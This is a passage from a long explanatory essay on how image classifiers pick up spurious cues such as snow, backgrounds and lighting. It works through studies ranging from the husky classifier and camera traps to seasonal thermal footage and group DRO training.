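The 12 students who named snow at the start had all suggested other patterns too, and they were much surer after seeing the explanations. No comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may come from being asked again, which hints that something is wrong. But that would not easily explain why the number of students naming snow rose from 12 to 25.

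*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reported a less encouraging result from a network trained on images of dogs and birds with backgrounds that gave away the label. Several explanation methods correctly highlighted the background, but participants were only unsure about the model and did not reject it outright.

The husky classifier is a clear demonstration of a spurious cue because the researchers built the cue in, but for the same reason it is not evidence of how often classifiers learn snow by accident. Ribeiro and colleagues say they trained the bad classifier "intentionally", but retellings often omit this. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk, which warns about machines that learn incorrectly and says only that a network "learned" that wolves were on snow and dogs on grass. Branwen jokes that in another 25 years students may hear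 that ecologists once trained the network to count wolves.

The same paper does contain an unplanned failure, though with text instead of images. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on a widely used collection of messages from online discussion groups to tell Christianity from atheism. It scored 94.0% in the held-out test but 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects, because it relied on words such as "Posting" in the message headers. A version trained without many of these words scored 88.6% in the held-out test and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

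### Familiar animals in new places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) opened *Recognition in Terra Incognita* with three photographs of cows that they had submitted to a commercial labelling service. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal, and in another seaside picture it identified the animal only as a "mammal". This has become a standard example of a spurious cue, but three pictures can't establish a cause. The service's training data may have included few cows on beaches, which would be a coverage gap. The top five labels for the beach photograph also all had confidences of 0.97 or more, so "cow" could have ranked sixth.

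Their main experiment was much stronger. It used camera traps, fixed cameras that biologists set up to take pictures when triggered by heat or movement. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) notes that most earlier attempts to automate the labelling used pictures from the same cameras for training and testing.

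Beery and colleagues chose 20 locations at random in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images and 15 classes of animal. They trained on images from ten locations, taken on even-numbered days, and tested on images from the same places on odd-numbered days. Alternating the days kept changes of season out of the comparison. A second test used nine locations that the classifier had never seen. The classifier was an Inception network pretrained on ImageNet, and these were its error rates on single images containing an animal:

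| | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so a change in class proportions probably doesn't explain the difference. More pictures from the same places didn't help much. In separate runs with cropped images, going from a quarter of the training images to all of them raised accuracy at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

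The classifier probably did worse at new locations for two reasons, a spurious cue and a coverage gap. Each camera had its own mix of species, so the classifier could use the scenery to guess the animal. Cropping out most of the scenery narrowed the gap in error between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, but not all of that improvement is due to the missing background, since cropping also makes the animal larger in the classifier's input. Even with the crops, the error more than doubled at new locations, which suggests a coverage gap in poses, viewing angles and light. In one failure, the classifier called a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84.

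Some images also contained too little information to identify the animal, and biologists often have to check other frames from the same burst. When Beery and colleagues took the classifier's most confident answer from each burst of whole images, the error fell to 17.7% at familiar locations and 34.5% at new ones, which left most of the gap between them. Finding an animal was less sensitive to location than naming it. A detector that only had to draw a box around each animal scored about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones, and the difference almost disappeared when it used bursts.

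These rates combine day and night pictures, so they don't show how much of the error is due to darkness. Poor light at night causes motion blur. Some of the cameras also used infrared at night while others used a white flash, so moving to a new location could change the lighting as well as the background. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these images, together with pictures from the African savanna, to test wildlife models across regions, and lists poor illumination at night among their challenges.

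### Swapping the backgrounds

A new camera location changes the background, the light and the animal's pose together. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed only the background. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, fish and vehicle, used software to cut out the objects, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version, the new background came from a random picture of the same class, so a fish might move from one underwater scene to another. In a second version, it came from a picture of a random class, and the fish might end up on a road.

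The first version is the control for the marks that cutting and pasting leave. For ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, the accuracies were these:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original photographs | Background from same class | Background from random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| The nine broad classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

In the first row, accuracy drops 20 points with the wrong background, but 14 of those points are already lost in the control, where the class of the background stays the same. The mismatch therefore accounts for only 6 points in the first row, compared with 14 in the second. Across all the networks, the mismatch lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points after training on the full ImageNet and by 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why the networks trained on the full ImageNet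 depended less on the background. Training on finer classes reduced the effect only slightly, and adding more training images from the same classes made no noticeable difference.

Networks trained on images with the object removed still classified 40% to 50% of test images correctly, against 11% for guessing. A little of this success came from the size of the removed rectangle, which gives a clue to the object. A network trained only on objects against a black background scored about 23% on the images with the object removed, apparently by using that clue.

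Another result attracted somewhat more attention than it warrants. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could find a background that made the network predict the background's class. That figure is a worst case, found by searching through many backgrounds, not the error rate a user would see. Even the most misleading insect background made the network label only about half of the other objects as insects.

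Xiao and colleagues counted 35% of images as needing their background, because the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. Some of these failures could have come from marks left by the pasting, or from a new background associated with the wrong class, so the share of images that need their original background is probably smaller.

Of these experiments, this one most clearly measures a spurious cue in ordinary training data. The backgrounds came from the same kinds of photographs as the training images, so unfamiliar scenery can explain little of the drop in accuracy, although some combinations, such as a fish on a road, were unfamiliar. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds, one of several methods for removing the cue, raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original photographs,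 where the background had been useful.

Newer networks, which had higher accuracy on ImageNet, were better than older ones at guessing the class from the background alone. Encouragingly, they also lost less accuracy when the background did not match the object, so their use of the object had improved faster than their use of the background.

### Cues that nobody planted

Xiao and colleagues set out to look for background reliance, but Thomas Dietterich came across it in his own project, the insect classifier that relied on bubbles. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes his account without a date. He says the classifier was "surprisingly good", but a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the answer, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. He was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

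The classifier learned a spurious cue even though its training data had no obvious coverage gap, with plenty of examples of every insect. Dietterich gives no figures and describes no failure on new photographs, so the only evidence is the saliency map and his own account. But he had no reason to invent a story that reflects badly on him. The case also supports Branwen's expectation that developers would catch such mistakes with visual tools.

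Branwen's page lists a similar case from a 2017 contest to identify fish in photographs taken on fishing boats. According to the contestant Gidi Shperber, a standard pretrained network solved the task almost immediately, but its failure on the contest's validation images showed that it had been predicting the fish from the boat in the picture.

An older case, from 1991, nearly ended in an accident. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student, taught a neural network to steer a military Humvee by having it observe his driving for a few minutes at a time. The network did well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. He tested the network's responses to many different images and found that it had been using the grass along the roadside to judge the road's direction. The grass was a spurious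 cue that worked wherever there was grass. The training drives apparently included no bridges, and without this coverage gap the network might have learned not to depend on the grass.

### What later work found

After 2020, researchers began to search for such cues class by class. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) asked online workers to label the visual features that a ResNet-50 used as either part of the object or spurious. The researchers then added noise to the pixels associated with each feature. For the oystercatcher, a shorebird, accuracy fell by 70.8 points when the noise was on a spurious feature and by 12.3 points when noise of the same strength was on a feature of the bird. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the spurious feature received much more noise in total. When the totals were roughly equal, the losses were 21.5 and 12.3 points, so the network still depended more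 on the spurious feature than on the bird's own.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that an ImageNet classifier labeled pictures of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there was no bird, even when bees were sitting on the feeder. A picture of an empty feeder tests this classifier in the same way that a picture of an empty snowfield would test a tank classifier.

Another method is to change an image step by step until the classifier assigns it to a chosen class, and then look at what has appeared. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), turning a coral reef into a "tiger shark" produced a shark, but turning it into a "white shark" produced the bars of a cage, presumably because people often photograph white sharks from inside one. For Granny Smith apples, the method produced watermark text. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*,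 Carter, Jain and colleagues found that networks could score highly on popular benchmarks even when the images contained no features that people would consider meaningful.

Researchers have also returned to Name That Dataset with far larger and more varied collections. They are concerned that better models may be able to exploit whatever bias remains, even as compilers reduce it. Xiao and colleagues had already found that as networks improved, they also became better at using backgrounds to classify images.

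Newer networks may rely less on particular cues. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) repeated the search with two more recent designs, ConvNeXt and Swin, and found the known spurious features only in some cases. The text on the Granny Smith apples no longer appeared. The researchers thought this might be because both networks had first been trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 22,000 classes, but they had not tested that explanation.

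## How much a change of season or light costs

Winter changes an object, its background and its lighting, whereas swapping backgrounds changes only the background. To measure how much a change of season or light lowers accuracy, researchers have tested classifiers on images from different seasons and times of day, or have added snow and darkness artificially. The two approaches measure somewhat different things.

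### What winter and low sun change in an image

Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, use a physical model of the light that reaches a camera from a point on a surface:

E = e × [(1 − ρ)² R + ρ]

Here e is the light that falls on the point, R is the reflectivity of the material, and ρ is the fraction of that light that a shiny surface reflects directly, without taking on the material's colour. On a matt surface ρ is close to zero, which leaves E = e × R. The time of day and the weather change e, and snow changes R.

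Snow changes how bright a tank is relative to the ground, which a uniform change in light does not. Suppose a dusty hull reflects 20% of the light, damp soil 10% and snow 80%. In 100 units of light, their brightnesses are 20, 10 and 80. Doubling the light makes them 40, 20 and 160, so the hull is still twice as bright as the soil. But when snow covers the soil, the hull is only a quarter as bright as the ground. The Laplacian in the Philco-Ford system cancelled a uniform change in brightness, but it would not cancel this one. For a pixel of ground with the hull on one side, it gives 10 + 10 + 10 + 20 − 4 × 10 = 10 on soil and 80 + 80 + 80 + 20 − 4 × 80 = −60 on snow. With a threshold at zero, that pixel would switch from white to black or the reverse.

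A dark vehicle contrasts more with snow than with soil, which can make it easier for a person to see. Whitewash that reflects 70% of light would remove most of that contrast. Snow that settles on the hull has a similar effect and also breaks up the vehicle's outline.

A low sun casts longer shadows. A shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so a tank 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of 1.4 metres with the sun at 60 degrees and 14 metres with the sun at 10 degrees. In a drone photograph, the winter shadow may be larger than the tank. Light from a low sun is also redder, because it has passed through more air, and shadows on snow look blue because only the sky lights them. Thick cloud removes nearly all shadows, so winter photographs can differ from each other as much as from summer ones.

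Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, so an object's contrast depends on how much its temperature differs from that of its surroundings. A person on a cold quay looks bright against a dark background. On paving heated by the sun, the person may be cooler than the ground and look darker than it. This reversal appears in some of the footage collected in Denmark for *Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues). *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) adds that the cheaper thermal cameras show only relative temperature, scaled between the coldest and warmest radiation in view. A hot engine in one corner could make every person in the picture look darker.

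### What human observers can still see

Russian tests on the Arctic Kola Peninsula give an idea of how much information snow removes. Grau, in *Polar Nights, White Nights, and Normal Days and Nights*, lists how far away observers could see a tank in daylight and how long they needed, on average, to find one:

| Background | Exposed tank visible to | Dug-in tank visible to | Time to find a tank at 500 m | Time at 2,500 m |
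|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 1.9 km | 1.3 km | 3 s | 7 s |
| Grass field | 2.6 km | 1.6 km | 9 s | 13 s |
| Snow-covered forest, tank painted white | 1.8 km | 1.1 km | 11 s | 44 s |
| Open snow, tank painted white | 2.2 km | 1.4 km | 12 s | 51 s |

In the open, snow and white paint together shortened the range at which observers could see an exposed tank by 15%. At 500 metres, observers took only three seconds longer to find the tank than on grass. The tank was harder to see but still visible, so if a classifier missed an exposed tank at that distance in a sharp photograph, lost information would be a poor explanation. It is more plausible at 2,500 metres, where the search took four times as long as on grass.

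Every tank on snow was painted white, so the tests can't separate the effect of snow from the effect of paint. The figures are also rough. The stated limit of visibility for a tank in a forest is 1.9 kilometres, yet observers reportedly found one at 2.5 kilometres in seven seconds with the naked eye.

Fog removes much more from an image. Grau gives visibility as 10 kilometres in clear air, 200 metres in moderate fog and 20 metres in heavy fog. Beyond those distances, the image contains little that a person or a classifier can use.

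### Training by day and testing at night

Lengyel and colleagues built the Common Objects Day and Night (CODaN) dataset to measure the effect of darkness. For each of ten classes of everyday objects, it has 1,000 daytime training photographs and separate day and night test sets of 300 photographs each. An ordinary network, ResNet-18, scored 80.4% on the day test and 48.3% on the night test.

The training had included random changes of brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. Branwen had expected such changes to make overall brightness a less reliable cue, and perhaps they did, but the network's accuracy still fell by 32 points on night images. Night photographs also contain lamps, glare and camera noise, and people photograph different scenes after dark. CODaN combines images from three existing collections, one of them made up of low-light photographs, so some of the drop may come from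 differences between collections, of the kind Torralba and Efros found.

Lengyel and colleagues recovered part of the loss without training on night photographs. They added a first layer that measures how sharply the image changes from point to point and divides the result by the local brightness. In the hull and soil example, doubling the light doubles both the difference between them and the brightness, so the ratio stays the same. With this layer the network scored 81.5% by day and 59.7% at night. The extra 11 points at night must come from evidence in the dark photographs that the ordinary network had failed to use. The remaining gap of 22 points could have any of the other causes.

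Lengyel and colleagues ran a cleaner test with computer-rendered images, which let them change the light without changing the camera or collection. They trained networks on ten classes of objects under one standard light and tested them under lights of other strengths and colours. The ordinary network's accuracy still fell quickly as the light moved away from the training conditions, while the network with the added layer was more stable. In the ordinary network, darker images changed the average values in every layer, so later layers received inputs unlike those they were trained on.

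### Eight months at a Danish harbour

Nikolov and colleagues used a fixed thermal camera above the harbour front in Aalborg, so the place and viewpoint stayed the same from January to August. They trained two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to draw boxes around people, using 100 frames from February, the coldest month. They then tested each detector on 100 frames from each of three other months. They measured average precision, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

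| Detector | Training months | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | February | 79.3% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| YOLOv5 | February and March | 86.9% | 66.4% | 61.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | February | 64.0% | 25.6% | 31.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | February and March | 69.9% | 39.1% | 33.8% |

Both detectors scored at least 30 points lower in April than in January. Although the average temperature rose from 4°C in April to 17°C in August, YOLOv5 did no worse in August than in April, and Faster R-CNN did slightly better. Temperature and humidity correlated most clearly with the results overall, but the strongest of these correlations for the detectors, 0.46 between humidity and Faster R-CNN's score, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

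The lower rows show the results after Nikolov and colleagues added 100 frames from a week in March. YOLOv5 gained 18 points in April and 13 in August. It also gained 8 in January, probably because it had twice as many training frames, so the new weather conditions may account for only about 10 points of the April gain and 5 of the August gain. This still suggests a coverage gap, since a few frames from slightly milder weather helped with much warmer months. A spurious background cue is less likely because the same quay appears in every frame, with or without people.

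Taking the 100 training frames from all of February instead of from its coldest day did not help the detectors. YOLOv5's April score was 53.9% when trained on the single day and 48.6% when trained on the whole month. In Nikolov and colleagues' figures, the wider sampling mostly improved the models that reconstruct images, although they conclude that it improved all their models.

A public contest in 2022 used a larger version of the data, with 1,689 two-minute clips and boxes for people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. Johansen and colleagues report the results month by month. These are the scores after training on all the February data, under a stricter measure that also demands closely fitting boxes:

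| | Jan | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv5 | 30.7% | 28.5% | 20.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 14.4% | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| Winning entry | 41.4% | 37.3% | 34.1% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 25.7% | 31.1% | 47.8% |

The winning team started from pretrained models, combined several of them and linked detections across neighbouring frames. Its score was 38% lower in July than in January, compared with 53% lower for the standard detector. The runner-up team used only a week of February data because the rest of the month had not improved its results. Extra winter footage apparently could not replace footage from other seasons.

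The winning entry did better in September than in January, even though January is closer to February, which suggests that some months contain easier scenes, whatever the temperature. People wear different clothes in summer, and the number and size of the objects in view also vary. To measure how much of the difficulty of July footage comes from its being unfamiliar to the detector, someone would have to train a detector on July footage and test it on other July footage. The contest did not include this comparison. A successor dataset, *LTDv2* (2025), should make it possible, with more than a million frames from nine months and records of the weather for each clip.

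### Sea ice and the changing mix of classes

In *IceBench*, Taleghan, Barrett and colleagues (2025) trained one model per season and tested each on every season. The models sort satellite radar images into open water and five types of ice, from new ice to ice more than a year old. Radar provides its own light, so darkness and low sun have no direct effect, but freezing and melting change the ice itself.

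The DenseNet network gives a single label to a square patch, while the U-Net network labels every pixel. When trained on images from all seasons, they reached F1 scores of 91.6% and 84.8%, respectively. The F1 score is high only when a model finds most examples of a class and is usually right when it predicts that class.

Training on one season generally made the scores less consistent, and the scores varied with the types of ice in the images. Models trained on summer images did best in summer and next best in spring, when thick first-year ice and open water are also common. They did worse in winter because their training images contained little of the young ice that is common then. Models trained on winter images did best in spring. The spring test images contained a lot of thick first-year ice and old ice, which were also in the winter training images. If an unfamiliar season were the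 main problem, these models should have done best in winter.

A changed mix of classes can lower a score in two ways. A model that has seen few examples of young ice may never learn to recognise it, which is a coverage gap limited to one class. The score can also fall even if the model recognises every class as well as before. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of open water and 50% of young ice right in every season. It scores 90.5% on a summer test that is 90% open water and 10% young ice, but 72.5% on a winter test that is half and half. The 18-point drop comes entirely from label shift, and comparing accuracy class by class would reveal this because neither class's accuracy changes.

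Taleghan and colleagues inferred the role of the ice types by comparing the class proportions with the scores. They did not repeat the tests with the proportions held constant, so they can't say how much of the loss would remain. Some probably would, since they also mention rare conditions, such as melt ponds, that change how a given type of ice looks.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. *IceBench* divided the year into melting and freezing periods, and its patch model trained on melting conditions in all regions scored 80% on melting ice and 45% on freezing ice. Another passage in the paper gives about 90% for the same training, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. The test set had only 20 scenes, spread over all seasons and several regions. The models received the month, position and air temperature along with the radar image, so for a model trained only on summer, the month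 values in other seasons would be unfamiliar as well as the ice.

### Snow added by computer

Natural tests use real snow, but many other things change with it, so artificial tests try to change only the snow. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, fog and brightness, to ordinary ImageNet photographs, with each kind at five strengths. Because the test compares versions of the same photograph, any loss of accuracy must come from the alteration. Comparing results across the five strengths can also show whether a classifier fails gradually or suddenly.

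The snow in ImageNet-C consists of flakes and streaks in front of the whole scene, with some whitening. The grass underneath stays visible, no snow settles on the object, and the shadows keep their summer length. The brightness corruption lightens the whole picture, so it doesn't reverse the contrast between a hull and the ground as snow cover does. A classifier could therefore do well on these images and still fail in a snowfield, or fail on them only because of the streaks.

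Image generators can produce more realistic winters, but they may also change things the prompt doesn't mention. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate photographs of a plate in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of them. The main reason was that the generated plates were almost all empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually hold food. When Vendrow and colleagues generated plates like those in ImageNet, accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it, compared with 6% for empty plates. Photographs of a real plate with and without food confirmed the explanation.

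The researchers used textual inversion to get images that match ImageNet. It leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the numbers that represent a made-up word until the word makes the generator reproduce the training photographs of one class. The word can then go into a request such as "a photo of a … in the snow". Without this step, a request for a tank in snow might also produce a different model of tank, a closer view or white paint, and the test would count the effects of those changes as effects of the snow.

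Vendrow and colleagues generated images for 23 kinds of change and tested many classifiers on them. Classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary generated images also tended to do better with a new background, such as grass. Their advantage was much smaller when the lighting changed, for example to dusk or studio light. Progress on standard photographs may therefore help less with low winter sun than with snowy ground.

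Generators don't always produce what the prompt describes, so researchers filter the results with another model. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a description, and kept 73% of the snow images. This can bias the test, because the filter is likely to reject images in which snow makes the object hard to recognise. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) checked a filter of this type against human labels. It removed 36% of the images that showed the right object, many of them difficult, which made a classifier's loss of accuracy look smaller than it was. Their own filter, which also compares each altered image with the original, removed 12%.

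CNS-Bench makes the amount of snow adjustable. For each class and each type of weather or style, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of changes to the image generator's weights. They multiply these changes by a scale s before adding them, so s = 0 gives the original image and larger values give more snow. They leave the changes out during the first quarter of generation, when the picture's general layout takes shape, so that the object mostly keeps its form. The benchmark has about 32,000 images at each of six levels, from s = 0 to s = 2.5.

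A classifier's failure point for an image is the scale at which it first gives a wrong answer. If it recognises a jeep at 1.5 but not at 2, the failure point is 2. With snow, the number of failures rose gradually, whereas with a cartoon style most occurred at a scale of around 1.5. Knowing this helps someone decide when to stop relying on a system, since a gradual decline gives more warning than a sudden one.

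Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather images with real weather photographs from a dataset called OOD-CV. They trained a ResNet-50 on that dataset's ordinary images and tested it on both. Its accuracy on the generated images stayed at about 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and then declined, most of all in fog. Even at a scale of 3, its accuracy was higher than on the real weather photographs. Dünkel and colleagues think the real photographs were harder partly for reasons unrelated to weather, such as lower image quality, and offer some evidence for this. Generated snow may also be easier than real snow because a generator tends to keep the object recognisable. Until someone separates the two explanations, a good score on generated snow is weak evidence that a classifier will work in real snow.

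### Real shifts and misleading averages

Another option is to photograph the same objects twice. In *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024) used aerial images from both Google and the French mapping agency of the same 7,686 solar installations. The panels and their surroundings are almost identical in both sets, so once the resolution is equal, any drop in accuracy must come mainly from the camera, the processing or the atmosphere on the day. Photographing the same vehicles in the same field in July and January would similarly isolate the effect of the season, without the artefacts of generated images, but would be slow and expensive.

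WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues released in 2021, brings together datasets in which the shift arises naturally, including wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals, and satellite images from later years and other regions. It reflects what users will encounter better than ImageNet-C does, but the cause of a drop in accuracy is harder to identify because several conditions change together and none of its tests isolates snow or season. *Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2023) describes a later collection that follows the seasons, with photographs from 38 Chinese cities over 47 consecutive months.

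WILDS reports accuracy in the worst region as well as the average for its satellite images, and the same precaution is necessary with seasons. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs, 950 from summer and 50 from snow. A classifier with 92% accuracy in summer and 30% in snow gets 874 + 15 = 889 right, or 88.9% overall. The 30% is illustrative, though close to what the press has reported for Project Maven in snow. If the classifier got every snow photograph wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 87.4%. Another classifier, with 90% in summer and 70% in snow, would score 89.0%, almost the same as the first, despite being far more accurate in snow.

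A separate accuracy figure for snow can still hide poor performance on tanks in snow. Suppose 40 of the 50 snow photographs show a tank and 10 show an empty field. A classifier that almost always answers "no tank" in snow might get all 10 empty fields right but find only 5 of the tanks, which again gives 15 correct answers, or 30%. Its worst-group accuracy, here the accuracy on tanks in snow, is only 12.5%. With so few photographs, the estimates are also imprecise. If the true accuracy is 30%, chance can move the result on 50 images by about 13 points in either direction. With 1,000 snow images, this would fall to about 3 points.

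## Training methods meant to ignore the background, from 2016

Ordinary training neglects small groups of photographs for the same reason that average accuracy hides them: they contribute little to the average. Suppose an army has these 1,000 labelled photographs:

| | Snow | Bare ground |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 475 | 25 |
| No tank | 25 | 475 |

A classifier could follow one of two rules. The snow rule labels a photograph "tank" whenever there is snow on the ground. It is right on 950 photographs (95%) but wrong on every tank on bare ground and every empty snowfield. The shape rule uses the object's shape and is right 90% of the time in each of the four groups. Plain training (empirical risk minimisation) compares only the average errors, 5% and 10%, so it selects the snow rule. The best combination of the two cues would still follow the stronger one, as with shape and brightness earlier.

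*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a similar example with many environments. One rule has a 30% error rate in every environment, while another makes no errors in half of them and has a 50% error rate in the rest. The second rule has the lower average error, 25%, so plain training picks it.

Researchers have proposed many training methods meant to make a classifier learn rules that are more reliable when conditions such as season and light change. All of them require something that ordinary training does not, such as a record of which photographs show snow.

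### Adding winter to the training images

The simplest remedy is augmentation, in which developers alter copies of the training images and keep the labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as "feature removal", because a classifier can't rely on a feature that varies at random. If developers gave each of the 1,000 photographs a random background, snow would match the label only half the time and the snow rule would score 50%. To do this, developers must know which feature to vary and be able to vary it realistically. Random changes of brightness and colour did not prevent the 32-point drop on night photographs that Lengyel and colleagues measured.

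In *Cross-Domain Image Classification through Neural-Style Transfer Data Augmentation*, Xu and Goel (2019) used style transfer to try to turn ordinary photographs of cars into winter ones. The method compares images using a pretrained network. The network's deeper layers respond mostly to what a picture shows, while correlations between the filters in a layer capture textures and colours. Starting from random noise, a program adjusts the pixels until the deeper layers' responses resemble those for the car photograph and the correlations resemble those for a winter scene.

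Xu and Goel trained three classifiers, replacing a fifth of the car photographs with styled ones for the second and with real blizzard photographs for the third. They tested each on 100 photographs of cars in blizzards and 100 of empty snowy landscapes, and averaged the results over 20 runs:

| Car photographs in training | Blizzard cars recognised | Empty landscapes mistaken for cars |
|---|---|---|
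| Ordinary only | 80.3% | 2.2% |
| One fifth styled | 88.8% | 8.6% |
| One fifth real blizzard | 96.7% | 23.6% |

They preferred the styled images because of the lower false-alarm rate, and thought the real photographs had caused false alarms by being too varied. A simpler explanation is that snow had become a spurious cue. The other classes, which included flowers, cats and dogs, apparently had no snowy images, so every snowy training image showed a car. Training on photographs of empty snow, labelled as such, might have prevented this. On a test with equal numbers of cars and empty landscapes, the three classifiers would score about 89%, 90% and 87%, so the winter images mostly replaced missed cars with false alarms.

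The styled images also didn't look much like real winter scenes. The classifier trained on ordinary photographs recognised only 10.2% of the cars in them, a far smaller share than in real blizzards. Xu and Goel left out cars that people couldn't make out under the snow, so loss of visual information had little effect on these results.

### Matching features across environments

Another approach trains the classifier to compute similar features for images from different environments. A domain-adversarial network, a design from 2016, has a second network trained to predict the environment from the first network's features, while the first is trained to produce features that make that prediction fail. CORAL, also from 2016, directly matches the averages and correlations of the features across environments. With either method, developers can match the training images to unlabelled images from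 the new setting if they have some, or match several training environments with each other if they don't.

The usual justification is a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For a choice between two classes, it limits the error of a classifier h in a new setting. In the form that *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives, it reads

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + d + λ

Two classifiers of the kind under consideration may disagree at different rates in the old setting and the new one. The distance d is the largest such difference for any pair. The best joint error λ is the lowest total of old and new error that any single classifier of that kind can achieve. *UDALM* (2021) explains that adversarial training aims to lower the first two terms together.

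Suppose the snow rule and the shape rule are used in a new place, where tanks appear in half of the photographs and snow agrees with the label half the time. The rules disagree on 14% of the original photographs and 50% of the new ones, so d is 36 points. The shape rule has the lowest joint error, so λ is 10% + 10% = 20%. The bound is 5 + 36 + 20 = 61% for the snow rule and 10 + 36 + 20 = 66% for the shape rule. Their true errors on the new photographs are 50% and 10%. The theorem holds, but the worse rule has the lower bound, because d and λ are the same for both rules and only the error on the original photographs differs.

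Matching is supposed to reduce d by changing the features. But d falls to zero whether the network keeps only shape or only snow, because half of the photographs in each place contain a tank-like shape and half have snow on the ground. λ is 20% for shape and 5% + 50% = 55% for snow, but nobody can calculate it without labels from the new place. With d equal, training therefore chooses snow, which has the lower old error. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) warns that a large λ rules out successful adaptation.

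Matching can also damage a good feature. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the true cause of a label may vary in frequency between environments. If tanks appear in half of the training photographs but only 1% of the new ones, an accurate shape feature should have different distributions in the two sets, and forcing them to match would make it less accurate. Some methods therefore match the features of each class separately. In the example, this would reveal the difference in snow, which lies under 95% of the tanks in one place and 50% in the other, but it requires labels from both places.

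### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the quantity that training minimises. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort the training images into groups by label and background, and look for the classifier with the smallest value of

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

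They compare it with upweighting, a simpler method that gives every group the same total weight. In the tank example, each photograph from a small group would then count 19 times as much as one from a large group. The objectives lead to these choices:

| Quantity to minimise | Snow rule | Shape rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (plain training) | 5% | 10% | Snow |
| Average error with groups weighted equally | 50% | 10% | Shape |
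| Error in the worst group (group DRO) | 100% | 10% | Shape |

The group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it when the group's loss is high, so that group has more influence on later training steps.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images.

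Memorisation initially limited group DRO. A large network can memorise 56 images, and once every group's training loss is close to zero, there is no worst group left to improve. With standard settings, group DRO classified all the training images correctly but only 76.9% of the worst test group. A much stronger penalty on large network weights prevented memorisation and raised this to 84.6%. The same penalty lowered plain training's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image misclassifies the small groups first.

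Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant they tuned. A group of 25 photographs would get about 4.4 times the addition of a group of 475. This raised the worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. A wider search over settings gave these final results:

| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
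|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Upweighting alone achieved most of the improvement, although it failed on a language task where group DRO did well.

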